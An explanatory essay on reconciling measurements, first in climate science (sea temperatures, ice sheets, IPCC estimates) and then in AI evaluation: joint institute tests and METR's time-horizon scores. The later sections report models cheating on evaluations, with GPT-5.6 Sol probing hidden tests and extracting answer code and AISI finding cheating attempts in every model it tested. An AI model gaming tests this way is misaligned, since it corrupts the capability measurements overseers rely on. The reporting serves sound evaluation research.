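Scientists don't know the real ocean's exact temperatures, but they can check a temperature record against instrument measurements. They did this in a dispute over whether global warming had slowed after 1998. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had described the years from 1998 to 2012 as a "hiatus". In 2015 NOAA scientists used a revised sea-temperature record to argue that warming in those years had been about as fast as in the decades since 1951. Critics questioned the revision, which had raised the recent ocean trend considerably.

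The problem was that the instruments had changed. In 1990 about 80% of sea-temperature readings came from ships, and by 2015 about 80% came from buoys. Ship readings were around 0.12°C warmer than buoy readings. If a team averages all the readings without correcting for this, the rise in the buoy share from 20% to 80% produces a false cooling of 0.6 × 0.12, or about 0.07°C, over 25 years. That is roughly 0.03°C per decade, and the record's total trend before the revision was only 0.07°C per decade.

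Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2017) avoided the problem in *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records* by assembling separate records from buoys alone, from satellites that measure infrared radiation from the sea surface, and from Argo floats, which drift through the ocean and measure temperature at different depths. None of these records mixed ships with buoys, so none needed a correction for the difference between them. The team then compared each record with the standard ones, using only the places and months that both covered.

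| Standard sea-temperature record | Trend 1997–2015, °C per decade |
|---|---|
| NOAA, before the revision | 0.07 |
| Japan Meteorological Agency | 0.08 |
| Met Office (HadSST3) | 0.09 |
| NOAA, after the revision | 0.12 |

The buoy and satellite records agreed with NOAA's revised version and showed significantly more warming than the other three. The evidence from Argo was weaker. It covered only 2005 to 2015, and three groups had turned the floats' measurements into different records. Two of those records supported the revision, while the third was compatible with both the old and new NOAA trends.

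Hausfather and colleagues distinguished between two kinds of support. NOAA's revised record already contained the buoy readings and gave them extra weight, so the buoy-only record was a replication, in which a different method gave the same result from the same data. The satellite record was closer to an independent validation because NOAA had not used it. (Even so, the version that ran to 2015 was not entirely independent of buoys. It did closely match another satellite record that was, for the years up to 2012 that both covered.)

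The Met Office had issued HadSST3 in 100 versions, and in the comparison all 100 showed less warming than the buoys. Anyone who took their spread as the full uncertainty would have ruled out what was probably the right answer. Hausfather and colleagues were unsure of the cause but suspected changes in the shipping fleet. The Met Office has since revised its record, using buoys as the reference and allowing for a decline in the engine-room bias since the 1950s and 1960s.

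NOAA's ensemble did better, though nobody could have told from the ensembles alone which one to trust. The choice of settings across its 1,000 versions implied a trend uncertainty of 0.013°C per decade. Hausfather and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the single-instrument records from how much those records disagreed with one another, and got between 0.009 and 0.014°C per decade. The two methods are quite different, so the match suggests that NOAA's spread was about the right size.

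### Getting ice-sheet teams to measure the same thing

In *A Reconciled Estimate of Ice-Sheet Mass Balance*, Shepherd, Ivins and colleagues (2012) counted at least 29 estimates since 1998 of how fast the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets were gaining or losing ice. The estimates ranged from a combined loss of 676 billion tonnes a year to a combined gain of 69 billion.

The estimates came from three methods with different weaknesses. Altimetry measures the height of the ice from a satellite, which gives a change in volume. To convert that to mass, a team has to know whether the lost material was packed snow, which weighs about 0.4 billion tonnes per cubic kilometre, or solid ice, which weighs about 0.9 billion. Gravimetry measures mass directly by detecting changes in the ice's gravitational pull, but the rock below is still rising after the last ice age, which also changes the pull. Uncertainty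 about that movement had added up to 130 billion tonnes a year to the uncertainty in gravity estimates for Antarctica. The mass-budget method subtracts the ice that melts or flows into the sea from the snow that falls. Both quantities are large, so a modest error in either can produce a big error in the difference.

The Ice Sheet Mass Balance Inter-comparison Exercise (IMBIE) brought together the teams behind these methods. They reprocessed their satellite data for the same periods and the same boundaries for each ice sheet, and they used common models for snowfall and for the movement of the rock. The three methods then agreed well, especially in Greenland and West Antarctica. For 1992 to 2011, Shepherd and colleagues estimated these yearly changes, with one standard error:

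| Ice sheet | Change in billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Greenland | −142 ± 49 |
| West Antarctica | −65 ± 26 |
| Antarctic Peninsula | −20 ± 14 |
| East Antarctica | +14 ± 43 |

The total is a loss of 213 billion tonnes a year. If the four errors are independent, the standard error of the total is about 72 billion tonnes, and the 95% range is a loss of roughly 70 to 360 billion. That range is 290 billion tonnes wide, while the earlier estimates spanned 745 billion.

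IMBIE's 60% narrower range does not mean 60% less disagreement, because it describes the error of an average, and averages vary less than single estimates. More importantly, much of the original spread arose because the surveys covered different periods. They lasted only 4.5 years on average, and ice loss changes a great deal from year to year. *Mass balance of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets* (Otosaka, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) reports that Greenland lost 86 billion tonnes in 2017 and 444 billion in 2019. A perfect survey of 2017 would therefore differ from a perfect survey of 2019 by 358 billion tonnes. Researchers who study smaller glaciers have the same difficulty. *Toward improved comparability of glacier mass-balance estimates* lists differences in period and area among the obstacles to comparing published figures, along with poor reporting and disagreement about which gains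 and losses to include.

Teams can agree on common periods and boundaries without making their estimates less independent. Sharing a model of the rock does reduce independence, because an error in that model affects every team that relies on it, and the disagreement that might have exposed the error disappears. Shepherd and colleagues had some protection against this. They chose Antarctic models that performed well against measurements of the ground's movement, and the mass-budget method does not depend on the rock. The teams in the 2023 update used a wide range of rock models.

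That update combined 50 estimates, of which 32 came from gravimetry. A simple average would have given gravimetry 64% of the weight because more groups work on it. Otosaka and colleagues instead averaged the estimates within each method before combining the methods. They also used a cautious rule for errors, under which the average of 16 estimates with equal errors has the same error as each of them. If the 16 were independent, the error would fall to a quarter. But grouping by method can give a single estimate a lot of weight. Only one team supplied a mass-budget estimate for Antarctica, so its result was used as the average for that method there.

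### When datasets share their data

A critic could say that climate datasets agree because they are largely the same dataset. Morice and colleagues compared HadCRUT5 with four other global surface records. Two of these, from NOAA and NASA, used the same collection of land stations and the same sea temperatures. The other two, from Berkeley Earth and from Cowtan and Way, used the previous version of the Met Office sea temperature dataset that HadCRUT5 uses. Oceans cover 71% of the planet, so for most of the Earth's surface the five records relied on only two sources, both of which drew on one international archive of ship and buoy readings. Morice and colleagues called the other records "independent" when they reported that HadCRUT5 now agreed with them better, which was a generous description given how much data the records shared.

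The objection is right about the raw data, since an error in the archive that no team has noticed could affect all five records. It is weaker against the processing, because agreement between teams that apply different methods to the same readings suggests that the result does not depend on one team's choices. The satellite teams' methods, by contrast, gave different trends from identical data.

Zumwald and colleagues think agreement among observational datasets is more likely to be a sign of accuracy than agreement among climate models, but they accept that the datasets may agree partly because they share measurements or methods. Some researchers who use several datasets to evaluate climate models have assumed that the datasets are independent, which Zumwald and colleagues consider implausible.

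Zumwald and colleagues suggest giving less weight to datasets that resemble each other. But two datasets can be similar because they share an error or because both are right, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone. If measures of similarity fail, the researchers suggest asking experts in a structured way how independent the methods are. They also suggest standardising the connections between processing steps, so that one team's method for correcting station data could run with another's method for filling gaps. This would show which steps the answer depends on, although it would add no new methods.

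The surface temperature initiative's open databank makes it easier to explain why two datasets differ, but any flaw in it affects every team that relies on it. The best way to address this problem is still to use a measurement with different weaknesses, such as checking buoy readings against satellite data or measuring the same ice by gravity, height and mass budget.

### From several records to one number

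Governments want a single figure for how much the world has warmed, and the IPCC has to supply one. Its 2013 report based this figure on one dataset, an earlier edition of HadCRUT, because it was the longest available. It showed 0.78°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2003–2012, with a 90% range of 0.72 to 0.85°C.

For *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, the IPCC averaged four temperature datasets that reached back to 1850: HadCRUT5, Berkeley Earth, a NOAA record, and one in which Kadow and colleagues used a neural network to fill the gaps in HadCRUT data. It estimated that 2011–2020 was 1.09°C warmer than 1850–1900, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20°C. This was higher than the previous assessment's estimate for 2003–2012. Part of the increase was real warming between the two periods, but new datasets and better methods accounted for about 0.1°C of it.

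The range had almost doubled in width, from 0.13 to 0.25°C, although scientists had more data and better methods than in 2013. The earlier range had been too narrow because it relied on the error estimate from a single dataset. Improvements in data and methods alone had since shifted the central estimate by more than the earlier range's margin on either side.

Giving the four records equal weight was itself a judgement. Three of them used Met Office sea temperatures, so a bias in those would affect the average over the oceans about three times as much as the same bias in NOAA's.

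The IPCC also had to judge whether air over the sea warms faster or slower than the water, which none of the four datasets could settle. All four combine air temperatures on land with water temperatures at sea, whereas climate projections usually refer to air temperature everywhere. Morice and colleagues note that in climate models, the air just above the sea warms slightly faster than the water. The available measurements of sea air suggested the opposite, but they are sparse and have their own biases. The IPCC concluded with high confidence that the two ways of measuring global warming differ by at most 10% in either direction, but had low confidence about which one is larger. It therefore kept the same central estimate for air temperature and widened the range.

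## Government institutes testing the same model together

The ice-sheet teams narrowed their disagreement by measuring the same ice over the same years. AI evaluators tried something similar in October and November 2024, when government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same tests. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which its developer, Meta, lets anyone download, and public tests of harmless skills. The aim was to learn how to test together, and the teams did not expect to discover anything new about Llama, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. (The network adopted its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a later meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement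 and evaluations driven forward*.)

The teams met every week and wrote down their choices as they went. All three ran two of the tests, and their scores differed on both.

### A gap that came from a bug

GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% ± 0.6 for Britain and 96.4% ± 0.5 for the United States.

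To find out why, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program then extracts the final answer from the text. If the program extracts the wrong part, a correct answer counts as wrong. If a token limit cuts the reasoning short, the model never gives a final answer. After the teams debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and its failures fell from 10.1% of the questions to 3.8%. The pipeline had therefore caused more than half of the failures Singapore first counted.

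The published margins could not have revealed this. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the standard error is 0.6 points at a score of 94.8% and 0.5 points at 96.4%. The British and American teams reported exactly those figures, so their margins covered only statistical uncertainty. Singapore gave no margin, but the same calculation would have put it at 0.8 points, even though the score was more than six points too low.

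Britain's score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the standard error of the difference. The British team had apparently used different worked examples, which may explain some of the gap. The Network still called the results "aligned", which seems fair given that every team's score was now above 94%. The Network had acknowledged from the start that the test was probably saturated.

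### A gap that came from design

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension by asking a model questions about a passage. The questions include some that the passage does not answer, to test whether the model makes something up. The teams followed the same broad strategy but wrote different prompts, partly to see how much the differences would affect the results.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
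|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The scores are F1 scores, which compare the words in the model's answer with the words in a reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the model gave, and

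F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference answer is "May 1932" and the model writes "It opened in May 1932". Recall is perfect, but only two of the five words match, so precision is 40% and F1 is 57%. The correct answer loses almost half the credit because of the extra words. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise its score without improving its reading. The American team spent extra time tuning its instructions to this test.

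The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, more than 20 times either team's margin. No bug explained the gap, and each score is correct for the prompts that produced it. The British score is the better guide to what someone gets by asking a simple question, and the American score is closer to the most the model can do. Britain and Singapore differed mainly in the four worked examples, which suggests that the examples were worth about four points. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so its score doesn't separate their effects.

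The three teams reported how the model performed across different prompting strategies, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found gave a fuller picture of what it could do. If they had agreed on one prompt, they could have got three similar numbers, but that would have hidden how much the prompt matters.

### Hacking tests from a common baseline

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise. Singapore tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, and Japan and Australia independently repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese.

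The third exercise moved on to testing agents. The network published its findings in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and a full report followed in January 2026. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of private information, which also tested whether language models can grade an agent's behaviour. The two models used as graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages.

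Britain led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, labelled Model E and Model F. The tasks were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text, often by exploiting a security flaw. The puzzles came from two sets. InterCode has 79, and Cybench has 40 at a professional level.

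This time the institutes first agreed on a baseline. The agent had ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Bash commands and Python programs. It ran at a temperature of 0.7 (a higher temperature makes the model's choice of each token more random). Each institute then changed some of the settings, one at a time. The variations were other temperatures, a limit of 5 million tokens, two alternative prompts, no Python tool, and no Bash tools.

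### Separating the effects

The institutes used HiBayES, a statistical method from researchers at AISI (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), to work out which changes mattered. It was designed for a problem that affects nearly all agent tests. Ten attempts at each of 79 tasks make 790 results, but attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. Real data fall between two extremes. If all the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If all ten attempts at each task ended the same way, nine of them would add nothing, and the standard error for new tasks of the same kind would be 5.5 points.

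HiBayES deals with this by giving each level of the data its own term. In simplified form, for an attempt with probability of success p,

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + benchmark + task + model + settings

The left side is the log-odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the terms add up to. Each term gets a range of plausible values instead of a single best guess. This range is usually reported as a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right.

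The method also uses results from other tasks to estimate the success rate on each one, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time across a benchmark but fails both of its attempts at one task. The raw success rate for that task is 0%, which is too pessimistic after two attempts. If the evidence from the other tasks is worth five extra attempts, three of them successful, the estimate becomes 3/7, or 43%. The other tasks count for less as a task gets more data of its own, so after 20 failures in a row the estimate would be 3/25, or 12%.

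*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, gives some support for this approach. It reports that methods that ignored the levels gave biased estimates and could suggest nonexistent differences between models. On an agent benchmark, the estimated effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data with HiBayES than with a resampling method that also allowed for the levels.

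Luettgau and colleagues also want credible intervals to inform decisions about thresholds. If the threshold for concern is 25%, few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous, so the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is more useful than the score alone. But that probability accounts only for the sources of variation included in the statistical model. The model for the joint exercise had terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test. Since the institutes varied different settings, a difference between their computers could have looked like the effect of a setting.

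### Small effects, with one exception

The choice of benchmark affected the scores most by far. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Someone who saw only the Cybench results would have thought both models were poor at hacking, rather than fairly good as the InterCode results suggest. The benchmarks differ in difficulty by design, so these scores don't contradict each other, but a "success rate on hacking tasks" means very little unless the test is named.

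Neither the prompts nor the removal of a tool had a significant effect on success rates. The agents got around a missing tool easily because the programs were still installed on the computer. An agent without the Python tool could start Python from Bash, and one without the Bash tools could run Bash commands from Python. But this could take many more tokens. On InterCode, removing the Python tool raised token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A success rate alone would not show that increase, which matters to anyone paying for the attempts.

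The token limit also mattered little. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes. Model E tended to get stuck and repeat itself. In 55% of the attempts that Seah and colleagues examined, it restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next. Model F did so in under 4%, and often just gave up.

Temperature was the exception. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's success rate hardly changed. (The key findings at the end of the report, and UK AISI's summary, swap the two models.) This difference may come from another setting rather than from the models themselves, because the institutes had restricted Model F to the 64 most likely tokens at each step and had set no such limit for Model E. Excluding unlikely tokens limits how much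 a higher temperature can hurt performance. Tests that change one setting at a time can't show whether its effect would be the same if the other settings were different.

### Faults that every team shared

The institutes also read transcripts and ran automated searches on them, and found that some tasks were partly broken. The instructions for one InterCode puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the actual file was "encrypt.py". That mistake directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agent had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser but could not be reached from the test computer. Both models failed all ten attempts at that puzzle.

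A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on InterCode and 40% of Model F's. These figures overstate the damage, because an agent can run into a fault but fail for another reason, and the tasks could still be solved by other routes. The ranking of the two models still deserves little confidence, because Model F would have come out ahead if every affected attempt had succeeded. Under that extreme assumption, Model E's score would have risen from about 68% to 72%, and Model F's from about 57% to 74%.

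Comparing the institutes' scores would not have exposed the misnamed file, because all of them used the same InterCode tasks. Climate scientists have the same problem with errors in a shared archive of ship and buoy readings. HiBayES can't find such a fault either, because a task with a missing file produces low scores just as a hard task does. A language model scanned the InterCode transcripts and flagged failed internet access in nearly all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, defined as those the agents failed more than half the time, but in very few of the easy ones. Such scans make mistakes, but some of the hard tasks may have been hard only because the computer had no working internet connection.

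### Why the pilot found more sensitivity

The pilot showed gaps of six and nine points. In the later hacking exercise, most settings made no significant difference, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds.

In the pilot, each team built its own pipeline, with its own parser and prompts, whereas in the hacking exercise the teams agreed on a setup first and then made small changes to it. The second approach measures parametric uncertainty. Removing the Python tool while leaving Python installed is a very mild change. Replacing the whole scaffold can have a much larger effect, as it did on GPT-5's hacking scores.

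The models were also too weak to benefit from some of the changes. Extra tokens don't help an agent that repeats itself, and both models had stopped improving much before 1 million tokens, but AISI has found that the strongest models improve a lot with bigger budgets. Low scores also make effects harder to see. Both models scored around 10% on Cybench, and a change in log-odds that raises a success rate from 50% to 60% raises one of 10% to only about 14%.

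Finally, the hacking exercise could not measure small effects precisely. On InterCode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with a prompt that asked for more reasoning, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one that included a worked example. Those drops are larger than the four-point gap between Britain and Singapore on SQuAD, but the pilot's margins of error on SQuAD were under half a point, so that gap was clearly distinguishable from zero. Seah and colleagues warn that their own intervals remained wide even with ten attempts per task. "No significant effect" here means that any effect could not be distinguished from zero, so there could still be an effect of several points.

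The institutes advised evaluators to test settings on a few representative tasks first, to set the token limit beyond the point where the score stops rising, and to check that every task is solvable. They also cautioned that stronger models, other benchmarks or larger changes might give different results.

### What the guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and announced its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Much of the guidance addresses problems that arose in the pilot. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. By that standard, the pilot's parsing differences on GSM8K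 needed fixing, while its different prompts on SQuAD were legitimate. The guidance also endorses preregistration, in which evaluators settle their methods before collecting data. The three institutes had discussed this idea after finding the GSM8K bug.

Evaluators should keep full logs and record the exact code and settings used and which company served the model. The company matters because the same model can have different capabilities depending on who runs it, for example if one company stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The Network recommends checking for degraded copies by comparing early results with the developer's scores or other published ones and investigating any large discrepancy.

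That advice is sensible, but a team that looks for bugs only when its score seems wrong will tend to stop looking once the score matches everyone else's. Singapore's parser got attention because its team's score was low. If all three teams had made the same parsing mistake, their scores would have agreed and they would have had less reason to read the logs. The automatic checks that hid the Antarctic ozone hole had a similar flaw.

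The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly question sets whose answers a program or another model can grade. It excludes agentic tests, uplift studies, expert assessments and attempts to defeat safeguards, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also notes. Most of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from these excluded methods, since hacking tests generally use agents, and biology tests often need experts or human volunteers. The Network refers readers elsewhere for agentic tests and plans to give them particular attention in its next guidance.

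The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow every recommendation and still publish scores nine points apart, as the British and American teams did on SQuAD, and it has no advice for a government that has to act on both.

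## One evaluator, three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The institutes in the joint tests got different scores because they used different prompts and code. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before OpenAI released it, and got three different estimates from a single set of runs. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest. The estimates differed only because METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated in different ways.

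### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it can do.

The current test suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and hacking. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, someone estimates the length. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. A note on methods that METR published in March 2026 gives the formula, which can be written as

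p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows an S-shaped logistic curve. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely.

With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, values close to those METR found for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at 12-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. The predicted success rate is 80% for tasks of about 1.2 hours. The curve is so flat that a small change in success makes a large change in the horizon. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60% and β stayed the same, its horizon would double to about 24 hours.

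A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

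### Three ways to count a cheat

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It thinks the prompts in that software and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

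| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none published |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. METR's intervals, like AISI's error bands, come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they don't reflect uncertainty about which scoring rule to use. The second interval includes 270 hours but not 11.3. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out very little.

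Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which two succeed honestly, two fail honestly and six are cheats. Its success rate is 20% if METR counts cheats as failures, 80% if it counts them as successes, and 50% (two out of four) if it discards them. On any one task, the third rate never falls outside the range between the other two. If all ten attempts are cheats, the first two rates are 0% and 100%, and the third is undefined because no attempts remain. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts were cheats on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model, which explains much of the width of the second interval.

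Each scoring rule suits a different concern. Counting cheats as failures measures how much work the model can do as asked. That is close to what matters for automating AI research, because a model that fakes a result has not discovered anything. But this rule can understate the model's ability, since a model may cheat on a task it could have done properly.

Counting cheats as successes measures how often the model can reach the goal by any means. An attacker who wants to get into a network doesn't care whether the model used the intended route, and finding a hole in a test environment takes some of the same skill. But this score greatly overstates research ability, because exploiting a bug in METR's software is little evidence that the model could invent a better way to train its successor.

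Discarding the cheating attempts is a fair compromise only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do without cheating. If it mostly cheats when it gets stuck, discarding those attempts removes failures and inflates the score.

METR would like to know how the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Each attempt in which it cheated would then have ended in an honest success or failure. So the answer lies roughly between the lowest estimate, 11 hours, and the highest, more than 270 hours, assuming that METR caught every cheat and ignoring chance variation. Narrowing that range would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

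The same problem had come up on a smaller scale in April with GPT-5.4. Counting its cheats as successes raised its horizon from about 5.7 hours to 13, a factor of 2.3, according to Smith on the news site gentic.news. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead only if its cheats counted. For GPT-5.6 Sol the factor was about 24, partly because the curve is flat. With a β of 0.6, raising a model's success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 87% is enough to raise its horizon from 11 hours to 270.

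### A verdict without a reliable score

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. But it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, the highest danger level in the company's safety framework.

METR's two reasons were the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the fairly steady long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research.

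Neither reason rests on METR's own runs. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so METR's verdict should not count as an independent second opinion. If those scores were too low, both verdicts would be wrong. The trend does not depend on OpenAI in this way, but relying on it means assuming that a new model will resemble the last few, and a threshold like Critical is meant to catch a model that doesn't.

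The verdict has held up well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR used an updated set of tasks for that result, so the two models' figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a true horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of its successor.

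Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that a score of 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's newest model therefore looked unremarkable under the usual scoring rule, but under the most generous one it scored far above anything METR had measured.

### What the curve assumes

Cheating aside, METR's estimates depend on assumptions about the curve and the tasks, several of which METR tested in its March note. The note starts with a mistake in the fitting program, which penalized steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too flat. No tasks are longer than 30 hours, so little constrains the far end of the curve, and for strong models a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

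Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the logistic curve, which would otherwise predict almost certain success on tasks of a minute or two. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this record was better than the real one, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

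The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of its estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true value. The longest tasks in the suite probably rank as the longest partly because their times were overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

The choice of tasks also affects the horizon. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks that the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the result simply showed how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

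METR concluded that reasonable choices generally stayed inside the published interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, that interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's conclusion is right for most of the changes taken one at a time, but it is less certain when they are combined. With only the private tasks and a correction for errors in task length, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve, which is around the bottom of the interval. METR warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers.

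Some corrections raise the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47% by including people who had tried a task and failed. METR's averages leave them out, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

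The time it takes for horizons to double was much more stable in that reanalysis. It changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. New tasks can change the doubling time more. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. But a capability threshold applies to one model at a time, so a steady trend is little help if that model's horizon could be off by a factor of two.

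A more basic doubt is whether the time a task takes a human is a good measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends that anyone who uses a time horizon also look at diagnostic plots of how well human time predicts the models' success.

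### Too few long tasks

All these choices affect the strongest models most, because few tasks in the suite are still hard for them. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

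Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are longer than the longest task in the suite. The 270-hour estimate is at least nine times as long, so it depends entirely on extending the curve beyond the data. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has an interval that goes past the longest task.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter before, had already called the expanded suite nearly saturated and said that METR needed longer tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make because timing one 40-hour task means paying a skilled person for a week's work, and that person may fail.

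### Other models cheat too

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case in METR's tests, but other models cheat too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model attempted to cheat in AISI's own capture-the-flag hacking tests. These tests require the model to break into systems, but only within limits. Searching the internet for a solution, for example, or attacking the computer running the test counted as cheating.

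*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rates. AISI examined 475 runs for each of five models.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol does not stand out here. With 475 runs, the standard error of each OpenAI model's rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so the differences between those three models could easily be due to chance. That fits METR's view that the rate depends on tasks and prompts as well as the model. Neither evaluator's figure is a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol.

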